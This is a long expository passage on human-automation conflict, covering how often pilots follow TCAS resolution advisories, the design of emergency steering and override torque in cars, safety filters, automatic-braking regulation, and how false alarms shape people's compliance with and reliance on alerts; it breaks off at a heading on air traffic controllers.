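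Climb and Descend resolution advisories (RAs) are the main problem. By Method B, 63 of the 270 crews who received one hadn't responded after eight seconds. Four seconds later, the RA had ended for 22 of them, four had moved the wrong way, and only one had begun to respond. Slow reactions are probably not the main reason, because more of these crews should then have started to manoeuvre by that point.

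Crews in level flight were especially unlikely to follow a resolution advisory (RA). Of the 38 who received a Climb or Descend RA, 24 didn't respond and only two followed it fully. The recordings don't show why. Crews who were climbing or descending followed their RAs more often, although some of them must already have been flying roughly as the RA required.

The type of operation also seemed to matter. Under Method B, airline crews followed 59% of resolution advisories and business jet crews 40%. Michalski and Drozdowski found no clear difference between European and other crews.

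Radar data don't show why a pilot didn't follow a TCAS resolution advisory (RA), so a pilot who ignored one because of a stall warning looks the same as one who never noticed it. About 65% of the RAs were Level Off RAs, which typically occur when an aircraft is climbing or descending quickly towards its assigned altitude and another is flying 1,000 feet beyond it. Both crews may be following the controller's instructions, and the aircraft would stay apart without TCAS. Many people in aviation think pilots often delay responding to a Level Off RA until they reach their assigned altitude. If so, many of the weak responses were deliberate, and some did no harm.

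### Whether following the RA keeps aircraft further apart

Michalski and Drozdowski compared the vertical distance between aircraft at their closest point for each type of crew response, using only encounters in which the aircraft passed within one nautical mile horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. Using Method A and pooling Climb and Descend RAs, they found that the average distance was about 450 feet when the crew followed the RA, 310 feet when the response was too weak and 230 feet when it was in the opposite direction. In the closest case, the vertical gap was 24 feet.

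One would expect this pattern if RAs work, but only five crews in this comparison followed them, while 23 responded weakly and ten did the opposite. Leaving out every encounter with more than 1,000 feet of separation may also have removed some of the most successful responses. The report's summary describes the safety benefit as confirmed, but the data better support its conclusions, which state that there were too few cases for statistical significance.

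For Level Off RAs, the pattern was weaker and sometimes reversed. When climbing crews received one, those who followed it passed 615 feet from the other aircraft on average, while those scored as opposite passed 872 feet away. Most of the crews scored as opposite were just late to level off at an altitude that was safe anyway, so disobedience didn't make them safer. One of these crews took more than 20 seconds to comply and still passed 952 feet from the other aircraft.

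The stronger argument for compliance comes from estimates of TCAS's overall effect. In *TCAS RA not followed*, a presentation for EUROCONTROL, Blajev and Drozdowski say that TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about five, and that better compliance would cut it further. During an RA, a crew can't know whether following it will prevent a collision.

### Why pilots say they resist

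Before the radar study, estimates of how often pilots failed to follow resolution advisories ranged from 1% to 35%. According to EUROCONTROL, the low figures came from IATA, which searched report databases for key words and found rates of 4% worldwide and 1% in Europe. The 35% figure came from European data collected in 2011, which counted every deviation. Pilots flew at the wrong vertical speed in 21% of cases, did not react in 11%, and responded in the opposite direction in 3%.

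American results were at least as poor. In 2007, James Kuchar and Ann Drumm of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory reported that only 13% of responses to Climb RAs around Boston were as prompt and strong as TCAS assumes, and about a quarter were in the opposite direction. The corresponding figures for Climb RAs in Europe were 22% and 18% by Method A.

EUROCONTROL and IATA surveyed pilots anonymously online in 2016. About 3,800 responded, and 1,387 of them had experienced a resolution advisory (RA) in the previous five years. Of those who answered the next question, 15% said they had been involved in an RA that the crew couldn't follow or didn't follow precisely. EUROCONTROL's infographic *TCAS RA Not Followed* misreports this as 15% of RAs. Many pilots had experienced more than one RA, and the study estimates that crews failed to follow about 11% of RAs.

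Even 11% is far below the radar figures, but the gap narrows if weak responses are left out. In the survey, about half of the pilots who described an RA they hadn't followed said the crew had made no manoeuvre or had gone the opposite way. That comes to roughly 6% of all RAs, compared with 10% in the radar study under Method B and 14% in the 2011 data. Pilots who climb too gently probably think they followed the RA, and many may not know that their response was too weak.

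Among 131 pilots who gave a reason for not following a resolution advisory (RA), 45% said they had seen the other aircraft or were avoiding it by eye. Another 15% said the RA ended before they could respond, and 11% said they were too close to the ground. Only 5% said they didn't trust the collision-avoidance system (TCAS), and 4% said they had received a conflicting instruction from a controller. EUROCONTROL judges that up to 38% of the reasons may have been legitimate.

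Pilots resisted resolution advisories (RAs) far more often at low altitude. Of the RAs that pilots described in detail, crews did not follow 34% of those below 3,000 feet and 7% of those above 20,000 feet. Method A shows a similar pattern for Climb RAs, where pilots did the opposite of what the RA commanded in 6 of 11 cases below 3,000 feet and 2 of 28 above 29,000 feet. But weak responses were also common at high altitude, where pilots are less likely to see the other aircraft in time. Seeing the other aircraft may therefore explain many of the refusals, but not most of the poor compliance.

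Pilots are right to treat what they see as evidence, but they may be looking at the wrong aircraft, and it is hard to judge by eye whether a distant aircraft is climbing or descending. In one of EUROCONTROL's examples, a business jet on approach received a resolution advisory (RA) to climb because of a small Cessna. The crew had the Cessna in sight and kept descending, without noticing that it was descending too. The two aircraft passed at the same altitude, 0.2 nautical miles apart. If the crew had followed the RA, the aircraft would have had more than 250 feet of vertical separation.

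A crew that trusts its own eyes over an RA can also disrupt another crew's avoidance maneuver. In November 2011, according to *TCAS RA Survey*, a Finnair crew kept a Thomas Cook aircraft in sight and continued to descend despite a Climb RA. The Thomas Cook crew had correctly begun to descend, and TCAS had to reverse their RA to a climb.

### Simulators and training

Pilots appear to comply much better in simulators. In experiments by the engineers Amy Pritchett and Elizabeth Fleming, they complied fully in 68% of runs and, across all runs, for an average of 96.6% of the resolution advisory's duration. The runs without full compliance must therefore have averaged about 89%.

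The simulator figure of 96.6% isn't comparable with the 38% from radar. A five-second reaction takes up a fifth of a 25-second RA, so the simulator figure must either exclude the time allowed for reacting or include many RAs that the aircraft already satisfied when the RAs began. Method A, by contrast, takes one reading soon after the RA, when many aircraft are still changing speed. Pilots in an experiment also know someone is watching them. The simulator results are better evidence of what pilots can do than of what they usually do.

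This makes it less likely that a lack of basic skill explains the weak responses in the radar study. Practice may still matter, because RAs are so rare that many pilots encounter them mostly in training. That training is often unrealistic. EUROCONTROL found that exercises covered crossing RAs, in which one aircraft must pass through the other's altitude, only about 30% of the time. No pilot reported training for an RA that reverses. In the radar study, crews failed to respond correctly to more than half of the RAs that became stronger or reversed, though there were few such RAs.

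Instructors also often warn pilots that an RA is coming, which removes the surprise. Among survey respondents whose instructors did this, about 15% described an RA they hadn't followed, compared with 10% of the others. EUROCONTROL concludes that training without a warning produces better reactions. That is plausible, but airlines that train without warnings may also train better in other ways, so the survey can't show that the warnings caused the difference.

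### Letting the autopilot fly the RA

Most pilots have to disconnect the autopilot and fly a resolution advisory (RA) by hand, as IATA generally recommends. Airbus offers an alternative in which the autopilot, if already on, stays on and changes the vertical speed itself. If the autopilot is off, the pilot can follow guidance on the flight display.

According to EUROCONTROL, an autopilot that can follow resolution advisories (RAs) aims for the vertical speed the RA requires plus 200 feet per minute, or for zero if the RA is to level off. It starts immediately and accelerates more gently than the standard pilot response allows, but the overall response is equivalent. When the RA ends, the autopilot returns the aircraft to its selected altitude. By 2017, this feature was available on every Airbus model except the A340. The pilots' and controllers' federations, IFALPA and IFATCA, advise crews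 who have it to leave the autopilot connected and watch the manoeuvre closely.

With this function, the aircraft follows the command even if the pilot freezes. It should also remove most weak and late responses, which are by far the largest group under Method B. It won't help if the pilot can see the other aircraft and disconnects the function for that reason.

There is much less evidence that it helps in practice. Crews of the Airbus A320 family followed 61% of RAs by Method B and 36% by Method A, compared with 54% and 33% for crews of the Boeing 737-800 and 737-900. Michalski and Drozdowski see no clear difference between the two manufacturers. In the survey, about 11% of the pilots who described an RA in an Airbus said they hadn't followed it, and the share was the same for Boeing.

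Neither study recorded which aircraft had the autopilot function or which crews used it, so these results don't show that the function fails. Differences between aircraft types are also unreliable here, since crews of Embraer regional jets had the best record in the radar study, but Embraer pilots reported more unfollowed RAs than Airbus or Boeing pilots in the survey. A fair test would compare the same type of aircraft with and without the function.

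Automatic execution also did poorly in Pritchett and Fleming's experiments when the resolution advisory was a crossing climb, which takes the aircraft up through the other aircraft's altitude. Automation can make the response prompt and accurate, but that doesn't guarantee a good result in every encounter geometry.

Airbus has a second function that prevents some RAs. After a traffic advisory, it slows the climb or descent as the aircraft nears its selected altitude, so that TCAS doesn't predict a collision with the aircraft at the next level. Pilots can do the same by hand, and IFALPA and IFATCA advise them to slow to 1,500 feet per minute for the last 1,000 feet. Preventing needless Level Off RAs this way seems better than leaving pilots to decide which ones to ignore.

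### False alerts near Washington

The "always follow" rule is hardest to defend when TCAS reacts to an aircraft that doesn't exist. On 1 March 2025, several crews approaching Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport received false alerts about nearby traffic. Some abandoned their landings and climbed away. At a Senate hearing later that month, Senator Ted Cruz said that the Navy and the Secret Service had been testing anti-drone equipment nearby on a radio band similar to the one TCAS uses.

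The first crew to receive one of these false alerts had good reason to follow it. They could not tell it from a real one, and following it meant only that they had to fly a second approach. An airliner and an Army helicopter had collided near the same airport a month earlier, killing 67 people, so a real conflict was easy to imagine.

For later crews, an alert was much less likely to be real, because there had already been several false alerts that morning and the controller could see no traffic on radar. Pilots and controllers knew this, but TCAS did not take it into account. Even so, the rule has no exception for an alert that is probably false.

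Crews on approach are low and busy, so leaving the decision to each of them would still be a poor solution. It would be better to act before the next aircraft arrives, by stopping the interference, sending aircraft to a different approach or telling crews to switch off RAs.

TCAS has a setting that leaves traffic advisories on but gives no resolution advisories (RAs). The international pilots' and controllers' federations, IFALPA and IFATCA, suggest using it where a local approach procedure requires it. With this setting on, the crew lose the protection of RAs, and TCAS units on other aircraft treat theirs as if it had no TCAS. Crews can also easily forget to switch back. In two weeks of European recordings, Michalski and Drozdowski found 696 airline flights, or 0.6%, that had the setting on for at least five minutes above 10,000 feet. They believe most of those crews had selected it by mistake.

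## What happens when driver and machine both steer or brake

When a car steers itself around an obstacle, many drivers grip the wheel or turn it the other way, often before they can judge whether the car is right. A stronger steering motor overcomes this resistance and prevents more collisions when the danger is real, but it also makes a false intervention harder for the driver to stop. Researchers at the German Aerospace Center tested eight variants of emergency steering and found none that handled both situations well. Automatic braking probably causes less conflict, because drivers in an emergency tend to brake anyway.

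### How a motor and a driver turn the same wheel

Haptic shared control means steering together with a motor that the driver can feel and push against. The software calculates the wheel angle that would keep the car on its planned path. The motor then applies a torque, or twisting force, in proportion to the gap between that angle and the wheel's actual angle:

T = K(θm − θ)

Here θm is the machine's chosen angle, θ is the actual angle and K is the gain. The motor behaves like a spring, pulling harder the further the driver holds the wheel from θm. The gain sets the spring's stiffness. Engineers say a stiff wheel has high automation impedance, meaning that it strongly resists a driver's efforts to turn it away from θm.

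In *The Effects of Driver Coupling and Automation Impedance on Emergency Steering Interventions*, Bhardwaj, Lu and colleagues (2020) compared gains of 5.96 and 18.46 newton-metres per radian. If the machine's chosen angle is one radian (about 57 degrees) to the left, a driver holding a 38-centimetre-wide wheel straight must apply about 31 newtons at the rim with the low gain and 97 with the high one, roughly the weights of 3 and 10 kilograms.

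The simulated road in their experiment also pulled the wheel back towards the centre, with 1.98 newton-metres per radian. Ignoring friction and inertia, a driver who adds a torque Th brings the wheel to rest at:

θ = (Kθm + Th) / (K + 1.98)

A driver who pushes with 5 newton-metres therefore shifts the wheel by about 36 degrees at the low gain, but by only 14 degrees at the high one. With no hands on the wheel, Th is zero and the wheel reaches 75% of the machine's chosen angle at the low gain and 90% at the high one. So a weak motor can steer too little even when the driver doesn't resist, although the software will raise θm as the car strays from its planned path.

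Wang and colleagues call this arrangement direct shared control. In indirect shared control, the software combines the driver's command with its own before anything reaches the tyres. This suits steer-by-wire cars, where the steering wheel sends an electronic signal and the software can ignore it completely.

### Resistance in the first second

Drivers often resist an emergency steering manoeuvre without deciding to. In *Driver behavior following an automatic steering intervention*, Fricke, Schieben and colleagues (2015) put 40 drivers in a simulator and had the car steer by itself just before an inevitable collision. The first time this happened, most of them held the wheel tightly or steered the other way. About half also braked.

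The timing of drivers' resistance suggests a reflex. *Comparison of Steering Interventions in Time-critical Scenarios*, another simulator study, found that drivers damped the movement of the wheel between 200 and 600 milliseconds. Two hundred milliseconds seems too short for a driver to notice the wheel moving, check the road and decide how to respond, though some of the resistance at 600 milliseconds may be deliberate.

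A more considered response comes slightly later. *Interaction design for automation initiated steering manoeuvres for collision avoidance* describes the German Aerospace Center's experiments, run by Hesse, Schieben and colleagues. On a test track, drivers turned the wheel less than 22 degrees against a justified intervention and more than 22 degrees against a false one. In a later simulator experiment, drivers facing a false intervention took about 0.7 seconds on average to pass 22 degrees. At 100 km/h, a car covers about 19 metres in that time.

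Drivers can tell a justified intervention from a false one, at least roughly, but much of the manoeuvre is over before they act on that judgement. Their earlier resistance is much less useful because it probably doesn't depend on whether the machine is right. A tight grip weakens both a swerve around a pedestrian and a swerve into oncoming traffic. It is also very weak evidence of whether the driver trusts the car.

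### Weak motor, strong motor or no connection

Bhardwaj and colleagues measured the downsides of this resistance. Their 48 participants drove a simulator at a fixed 60 km/h and could only steer. Pedestrians, deer and vehicles entered the lane from the right, leaving about one second to avoid them. The machine steered left.

One group of 16 drivers had the low-impedance wheel and another had the high-impedance wheel. In the third group, the wheel still moved under the drivers' hands, but turning it had no effect while the machine was steering.

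The machine worked as intended for each driver's first eight obstacles, then failed in the last trial. For half of each group, it did nothing when an obstacle appeared. For the other half, it steered into oncoming traffic although the lane ahead was clear.

| Collisions | Low impedance | High impedance | Driver disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Justified intervention** | 29 of 128 | 6 of 128 | 0 of 128 |
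| **False intervention** | 3 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| **Machine stayed idle** | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

When the machine steered correctly, the strong motor cut collisions from 23% to 5%, and disconnecting the driver eliminated them. When the machine steered into traffic, five of the eight drivers with the weak motor avoided a collision, compared with one of the eight with the strong motor. Drivers with the strong motor said they had recognised the fault but couldn't overpower the wheel in time.

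The cases where the machine never switched on are harder to interpret. The motor wasn't steering against anyone, so drivers in the two connected groups faced much the same physical task. If the difference between them is real, it probably comes from what the drivers had got used to. Drivers in the disconnected group reported relying on the machine and reacting late or not at all, which fits over-reliance, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

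### How often the machine has to be right

These results make it possible to estimate when a weak motor is better than a strong one. Let q be the share of interventions that are false, and suppose that every collision costs the same. The average number of collisions per intervention is:

- low impedance: (29/128)(1 − q) + (3/8)q
- high impedance: (6/128)(1 − q) + (7/8)q

The strong motor prevents about 18 more collisions per 100 justified interventions but causes 50 more per 100 false ones. Low impedance therefore results in fewer collisions when the share of interventions that are false, q, exceeds 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.50), or about 26%.

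The threshold rule for yielding also applies to the design of the wheel. A stiff (high-impedance) wheel makes the driver yield, which leads to fewer collisions than a low-impedance wheel when at least 74% of interventions are justified. On these figures, however, disconnecting the driver gives the fewest collisions when q, the share of unjustified interventions, is below about 27%, and low impedance gives the fewest above that. High impedance is never the best of the three, though a single collision more or less could change this.

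The 26% is a very rough estimate, because the results for false interventions come from groups of eight. If one more driver had crashed with the weak motor and one fewer with the strong motor, the break-even would be 42%. With one fewer crash in the weak-motor group and one more in the strong-motor group, it would be 19%. Even the 128 justified interventions in each group came from only 16 people.

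A head-on collision is also probably worse than hitting a deer. If collisions during false interventions do twice as much harm, the break-even falls to 15%. But every false intervention in the experiment steered the car into oncoming traffic. If only one in ten did so on real roads, and the rest did no harm, the break-even would rise to 78%.

The experimenters had also told participants that the machine would always switch on and help them avoid obstacles. By the last trial, it had done so for eight obstacles in a row, so the drivers had good reason to yield. People who knew that the system sometimes made mistakes might have stopped more of the false manoeuvres, but also resisted more of the justified ones.

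Nobody can tell whether a real emergency steering system would fall above or below 26% without knowing how often it acts when there is no danger. A low false-alarm rate is not enough to determine this, as the earlier worked example showed.

### Disconnecting the driver for half a second

Hesse and colleagues wanted to keep drivers from interfering with a justified automatic manoeuvre while leaving them able to stop a mistaken one. In their first experiment, 40 people drove a simulator at 100 km/h. A vehicle appeared 2.1 seconds ahead, too close to avoid by braking alone. For three of the four groups, the car steered itself 0.7 seconds later with up to 9.9 newton-metres of torque. Some drivers got a warning first, either a beep or a double tug of the wheel in the direction of the manoeuvre.

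The second experiment used a real car with steer-by-wire on a test track. For one group, the wheel stayed connected throughout. For another, the driver's steering had no effect for half a second, after which the driver could regain control by steering against the manoeuvre. In the third experiment, again in the simulator, the driver's steering had no effect until they had turned the wheel 22 degrees against the manoeuvre.

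In each experiment, a false intervention followed the real emergency. Hesse and colleagues counted the false intervention as controlled if the car moved less than 0.85 metres sideways.

| Design | Collisions avoided | False interventions controlled |
|---|---|---|
| **Connected, strong torque** | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| **The same, with a tug first** | 5 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| **The same, with a beep first** | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
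| **Connected, test track** | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| **Disconnected for half a second, test track** | 14 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| **Disconnected until 22 degrees of counter-steering** | 12 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| **The same, with a tug first** | 12 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| **The same, with a vibration first** | 13 of 14 | 0 of 14 |

Without automatic steering, every driver in all three experiments crashed. They mostly braked and hardly steered. Earlier studies also found that most drivers tend to brake even when swerving would be better, according to *Interaction design of automatic steering for collision avoidance* (Heesen, Dziennus and colleagues, 2015). This is a strong argument for automatic steering over relying on the driver's reflexes.

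The trade-off was clearest on the test track. With the wheel connected, the machine moved the car only 9 centimetres further sideways than drivers managed without help, and all 15 drivers hit the (virtual) obstacle. But all 15 easily controlled the false intervention. Disconnecting the driver almost exactly reversed both results. For safety, the false interventions took place at 30 km/h and the emergency tests at 50, so the comparison slightly overstates both how poorly the connected wheel worked in emergencies and how easily drivers could control false interventions with it.

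Bhardwaj's low-impedance drivers avoided 77% of collisions, but the test-track drivers avoided none. Differences in the motors and manoeuvres could account for much of the gap. Bhardwaj's participants also knew that obstacles would appear and that the car would steer around them, while the test-track drivers thought they were trying out a new kind of steering. People who expect the wheel to move may well resist it less.

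Counter-steering seemed a promising way to return control because it let drivers act on their own judgement without a tight grip spoiling the manoeuvre. In the third experiment, all the drivers regained control during the false intervention and cut the manoeuvre short. The car moved 1.7 to 2 metres sideways, compared with about 3 metres around a real obstacle, but it still left its lane every time. Hesse and colleagues point out that at 100 km/h, even a reaction within half a second would have come too late to keep the sideways movement within 0.85 metres.

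They conclude that a driver may not be able to control a false steering intervention at all in emergencies like these. If so, designers can't rely on the driver to correct the machine's mistakes, and an effective emergency steering system would have to be extremely reliable before anyone sold it.

### Adjusting the machine's strength

A motor could also be weak most of the time and strong only when its force is needed. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest making the wheel stiff when the machine's confidence is high and loose otherwise.

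Marcano, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Validation of critical maneuvers based on shared control*, tested a simpler version that depends on distance. In a moving simulator, a motorcycle strayed into the path of a car travelling at 105 km/h. The motor's maximum torque rose from 3 to 12 newton-metres once the predicted gap between them fell below 50 metres. Eight drivers had 7 crashes in 72 encounters without steering help and 2 in 81 with it, both involving the same driver.

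The drivers rated the help as useful but disagreed about how it felt. Some found the sudden intervention unpleasant but still wanted it. The experiment had only eight drivers, and each encountered the motorcycle repeatedly, so it provides little evidence about how drivers respond the first time.

A rule based on distance also has a weakness that the experiment didn't test. If a faulty sensor reports a motorcycle that isn't there, the motor will be strongest when the driver needs to overpower it. Basing the rule on the machine's confidence instead helps only if that confidence is low when the machine is wrong.

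George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control over Partially Automated Driving*, studied machine errors that drivers had to correct. In their simulator, 24 people repeatedly overtook slower traffic while the machine helped to steer, and once in each drive the machine steered towards a motorcyclist without warning. In one mode, driver and machine steered together throughout. In the other, a form of traded control, the machine stopped steering as soon as the driver applied 0.2 newton-metres of torque, a very light touch, and resumed after the driver had stopped steering for more than a second.

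Drivers reacted sooner, used less peak force and stayed further from a collision when they shared the wheel. This suggests that continuous involvement helps people resist at the right time. However, George and colleagues measured the start of a reaction differently in the two modes, which may partly explain the difference in reaction times. They had also warned participants that the system might cause collisions, the opposite of what Bhardwaj's participants were told.

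Steering help causes much less conflict when it supports what the driver already intends to do. Morales-Alvarez, Certad and colleagues (2022), in *Automated Driving Systems*, tested a self-driving car that signalled its driver to take over when boxes fell onto the road 100 metres ahead, about 4.5 seconds away at 80 km/h. Without steering help, 20 of the 23 drivers hit the boxes when they had been reading from a phone. That fell to 6 when a gentle steering torque guided them around the boxes. Among drivers who had been doing nothing else, the help reduced collisions from 15 to 9.

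The guidance sped up the start of the manoeuvre only for drivers who had been reading. The others must have benefited mainly by steering better once they had begun. Unlike Hesse's drivers, the drivers in this study knew they had to act and had several seconds to do it, so their success doesn't show that a gentle torque would work in a one-second emergency.

### Why braking causes less conflict

Drivers' reflexes oppose automatic steering but mostly support automatic braking. Stiffening the arms weakens an automatic swerve, whereas stamping on the brake pedal adds to the braking already under way. To resist automatic braking, the driver has to press the accelerator, which is less instinctive.

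This makes yielding easier in a real emergency, and it probably makes people yield to false braking too, at least at first.

Whether a sudden loss of speed matters depends mainly on the vehicle behind. Suppose a car at 65 mph loses 20 mph in one second, the harshest case in the range NHTSA gave for the Teslas. If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes firmly, at 6 metres per second squared, the gap shrinks by about 16 metres, so anyone following less than about half a second behind will hit the car. If the car loses the same speed over three seconds, the gap shrinks by only about 7 metres.

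In the one-second case, the driver can do almost nothing in time. In the three-second case, pressing the accelerator halfway through the braking would prevent about half of the speed loss. Resisting is therefore more useful against long, fairly gentle false braking than against short, hard false braking. Heavy trucks need more room to stop than these figures assume.

Many drivers brake during an automatic swerve, and they may be trying to stop the manoeuvre or simply reacting to danger. Hesse and colleagues leave open whether the car should cancel the swerve when the driver brakes or ignore the braking. Ignoring it would protect justified manoeuvres but take away the control that most drivers use first.

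### Safety filters

A safety filter checks the driver's inputs many times a second and changes them only if they would make an accident unavoidable or too likely. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) tested two kinds of filter in a motor-racing simulator with 83 drivers, most of whom had no racing experience.

Both filters use V, a learned estimate of the smallest margin the car would have to the track edge or another car if it were driven as well as possible from then on. If V falls below zero, the car can no longer avoid an accident. The last-resort filter does not intervene until V reaches zero, and then it takes over completely.

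The other filter acts earlier and more gently. It chooses the steering, throttle and braking closest to the driver's own that meet the condition:

Q ≥ γV

Here Q is the smallest margin that the best possible driving could maintain after that action, and γ is a number that is at least 0 and less than 1. Oh and colleagues set γ at 0.7, so no single action may cut the remaining margin by more than 30%. For example, if V is 10 metres, the filter allows any action that leaves at least 7 metres.

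The software chooses an action by trying 2,000 mixtures of the driver's input and its own safest response, then picking the one closest to the driver's input that it judges safe. This means finding the highest safe value of λ, the human's share of control in Wang's formula. The software repeats the search up to 30 times a second, and arrows on the screen show the driver what it has changed.

The gentler filter intervened during 30% of the drive, compared with 20% for the last-resort filter, but its average correction was about 40% smaller. Drivers using the gentler filter left the track significantly less often than drivers with no filter. They also reported more control and a smoother drive than those with the last-resort filter. The two filters did not differ significantly in safety, and neither clearly reduced collisions with other cars.

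These results show that people feel less overruled by frequent small corrections than by rare large ones. This is useful because some drivers switch off assistance that annoys them, even when it works. But drivers couldn't overpower either filter, whereas they can overpower a motorised wheel. Oh and colleagues also did not introduce deliberate errors, and drivers might find a wrong correction harder to notice when it is smooth than when it is abrupt.

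Participants may also have come to rely too much on the filters. They drove for five minutes without help, ten minutes with their assigned filter or none, and a final five minutes without help. In the last session, average lap times got worse in both filter groups and kept improving in the group that never had a filter, but the differences were not statistically significant.

*Cyber Racing Coach* (2025) describes a possible remedy, in which the steering help fades as the driver improves. In an experiment with human drivers, this produced faster and more consistent driving than the alternatives. But its purpose was to teach racing, and a safety system can't fade if drivers still need it in a rare emergency.

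*SAFe-Copilot* (2025) chooses between the driver's plan and the machine's, rather than just adjusting inputs, based on signs of how confident each is. It reduced collisions in a standard driving simulation. If it chose the machine's plan, the car would carry out a different manoeuvre from the one the driver intended, which seems more likely to cause automation surprise than a small correction.

### What the rules let drivers override

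Bhardwaj and colleagues note that drivers are expected to keep some control of the car under both the law and industry codes, a principle they trace to the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic. Hesse and colleagues say the law hasn't settled whether a car may disconnect its driver from the controls at all, or who would be liable if it did so wrongly. Aircraft designers have been more willing to build in limits that the pilot can't exceed.

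The UN limits the force needed to override emergency steering to 50 newtons, which is a torque of 9.5 newton-metres on a wheel 38 centimetres across. Bhardwaj's high-impedance wheel would exceed that limit once the driver held it more than about 30 degrees from the machine's target angle. The 12 newton-metres that Marcano and colleagues used would also exceed it.

A limit on force doesn't guarantee that drivers can override the machine in time. In Hesse's first experiment, the motor's force peaked at about 52 newtons on a wheel of that size, almost exactly at the limit, yet two-thirds of the drivers failed to control the false intervention. A better test would measure how far the car moves before an unprepared driver stops it.

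In the United States, the main rule on automatic braking is in doubt. NHTSA issued the rule, FMVSS 127, in May 2024 and gave carmakers until September 2029 to meet its performance requirements. It covers all new light vehicles and includes pedestrian braking and forward collision warnings. According to the Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), the agency clarified the warning requirements that November and corrected one of the pedestrian tests. In January 2025, NHTSA delayed the effective date of those changes.

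The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, has asked a federal appeals court to review the standard. Harris, Cheatum and Brown wrote in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (April 2026) that the litigation and a freeze by the Trump administration had left carmakers unsure whether, when and in what form the standard would take effect.

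## How false interventions and past experience change willingness to yield

False alarms mainly make people slower or less willing to act when a safety system signals danger, while missed dangers mainly make them stop trusting that they are safe when it is silent. False alarms often damage that trust too. But frequent false alarms don't always lead people to ignore a system. Air traffic controllers kept responding to true alerts even though nearly half of their alerts were false. Fighter pilots have largely accepted a system that takes control of their aircraft, because it waits until they would already have acted themselves.

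### What false alarms and misses teach

The distinction between compliance with alarms and reliance on their silence comes from Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004). Users should comply more when a larger share of alarms are true, and rely more when silence more often means safety. False alarms would therefore reduce only compliance in perfectly sensible users, while misses would reduce only reliance.

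Early experiments partly supported this. Stephen Dixon and Christopher Wickens had pilots fly a simulated drone and search for targets while an imperfect aid monitored the drone's gauges for failures. Misses affected only reliance, but false alarms seemed to affect both reliance and compliance. A follow-up by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, used eye tracking to compare aids that were 60% reliable and prone to either false alarms or misses. Frequent false alarms drew the pilots' eyes to the gauges and away from their other tasks, an effect expected only from misses. But pilots in these studies typically met just two or three errors of the more common kind, too few to settle the question.

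Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, exposed people to far more errors. Their 32 students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. In half of the 80 trials, the gauge left its safe range and the student had to press a button. One group had no aid, and another had a voice alarm that was always right. A third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but sounded in 32 of the 40 safe trials. The fourth group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The experimenters told students in advance which kind of error to expect.

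| | No aid | Perfect aid | Many false alarms | Many misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Time to report a failure when the alarm was right** | 0.91 s (no alarm) | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |
| **Sensitivity to failures (d′)** | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |

Misses did not reduce compliance. Students with an alarm that missed some failures responded to it as quickly as those with the perfect alarm. But they did not assume that silence meant nothing was wrong, and they caught 95% of the failures it missed.

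False alarms worsened how students responded to both the alarm and its silence. Students whose aid gave false alarms took about four times as long to respond to a true alarm as those with the perfect aid, and they detected failures less well than students with no aid. They also did worse at the joystick task while the alarm was silent, apparently because they were checking the gauge unnecessarily, even though the alarm had never missed a failure.

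Dixon and colleagues offer three explanations. Frequent alarms may distract people. False alarms are also easier to notice than misses, so people may conclude that the system is bad in general. Or people may look at the gauge early so they can judge the next alarm faster. Dixon and colleagues doubt this last explanation because the students' decisions were slower, but those decisions might have been even slower without the early look.

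The groups had only eight students each, one of whom the researchers excluded, and no driver will face 32 false interventions in 40 minutes. Still, most of the students' lost compliance was double-checking, which delayed them by about 1.3 seconds per true alarm. That delay matters for overrides because a car at 65 mph travels about 37 metres in that time.

### Crying wolf and matching the odds

In the cry-wolf effect, false alarms make people respond late or not at all to true ones. This can be rational, because if enough alarms are false, the probability of danger when one sounds can be too low to justify yielding.

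People often respond to alarms at about the rate at which the alarms have been true, a pattern called probability matching. The psychologist James Bliss and colleagues demonstrated it in 1995 with students who worked on another task while hearing alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About nine in ten roughly matched their response rate to the share of true alarms.

Matching, or responding to alarms at the same rate as they are true, is usually a poor strategy, though it seems reasonable. Suppose that 75% of alarms are true, that both kinds of mistake cost the same, and that the person has no other evidence. Someone who always responds will be right 75% of the time, but someone who responds to a random 75% of alarms will be right only 62.5% of the time, because they will ignore a quarter of the true alarms and respond to three-quarters of the false ones.

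Matching the response rate to the share of true alarms does much worse than always responding when missing a danger is very harmful. Suppose 25% of alarms are true, and ignoring a true one does 20 times as much harm as responding to a false one. If responding to a false alarm counts as 1 unit of harm, always responding causes an average of 0.75 units per alarm, while responding to a random 25% of alarms causes about 3.9.

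People can also judge alarms well even when their overall response rate looks like matching. In the false-alarm group of the gauge experiment, about 56% of the alarms were true, and students responded to about 67% of all alarms. But they responded to 93% of the true alarms and only 35% of the false ones. They therefore made roughly 14 mistakes in 72 alarms, compared with 32 for someone who always responded and about 36 for someone who matched at random. The students did well because they had time to read the gauge, sometimes 18 seconds or more. A driver whose car has just braked has less time, so their response will depend much more on what they remember of earlier interventions.

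People can also learn too little from a warning system's poor record. *Effects of Warning Validity and Proximity on Responses to Warnings* (Meyer, 2001) describes an experiment in which students did a task that resembled controlling a production line. The students only partly adjusted to how informative a warning was, and they kept responding to uninformative warnings until the end of the experiment.

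### Why air traffic controllers didn't stop responding

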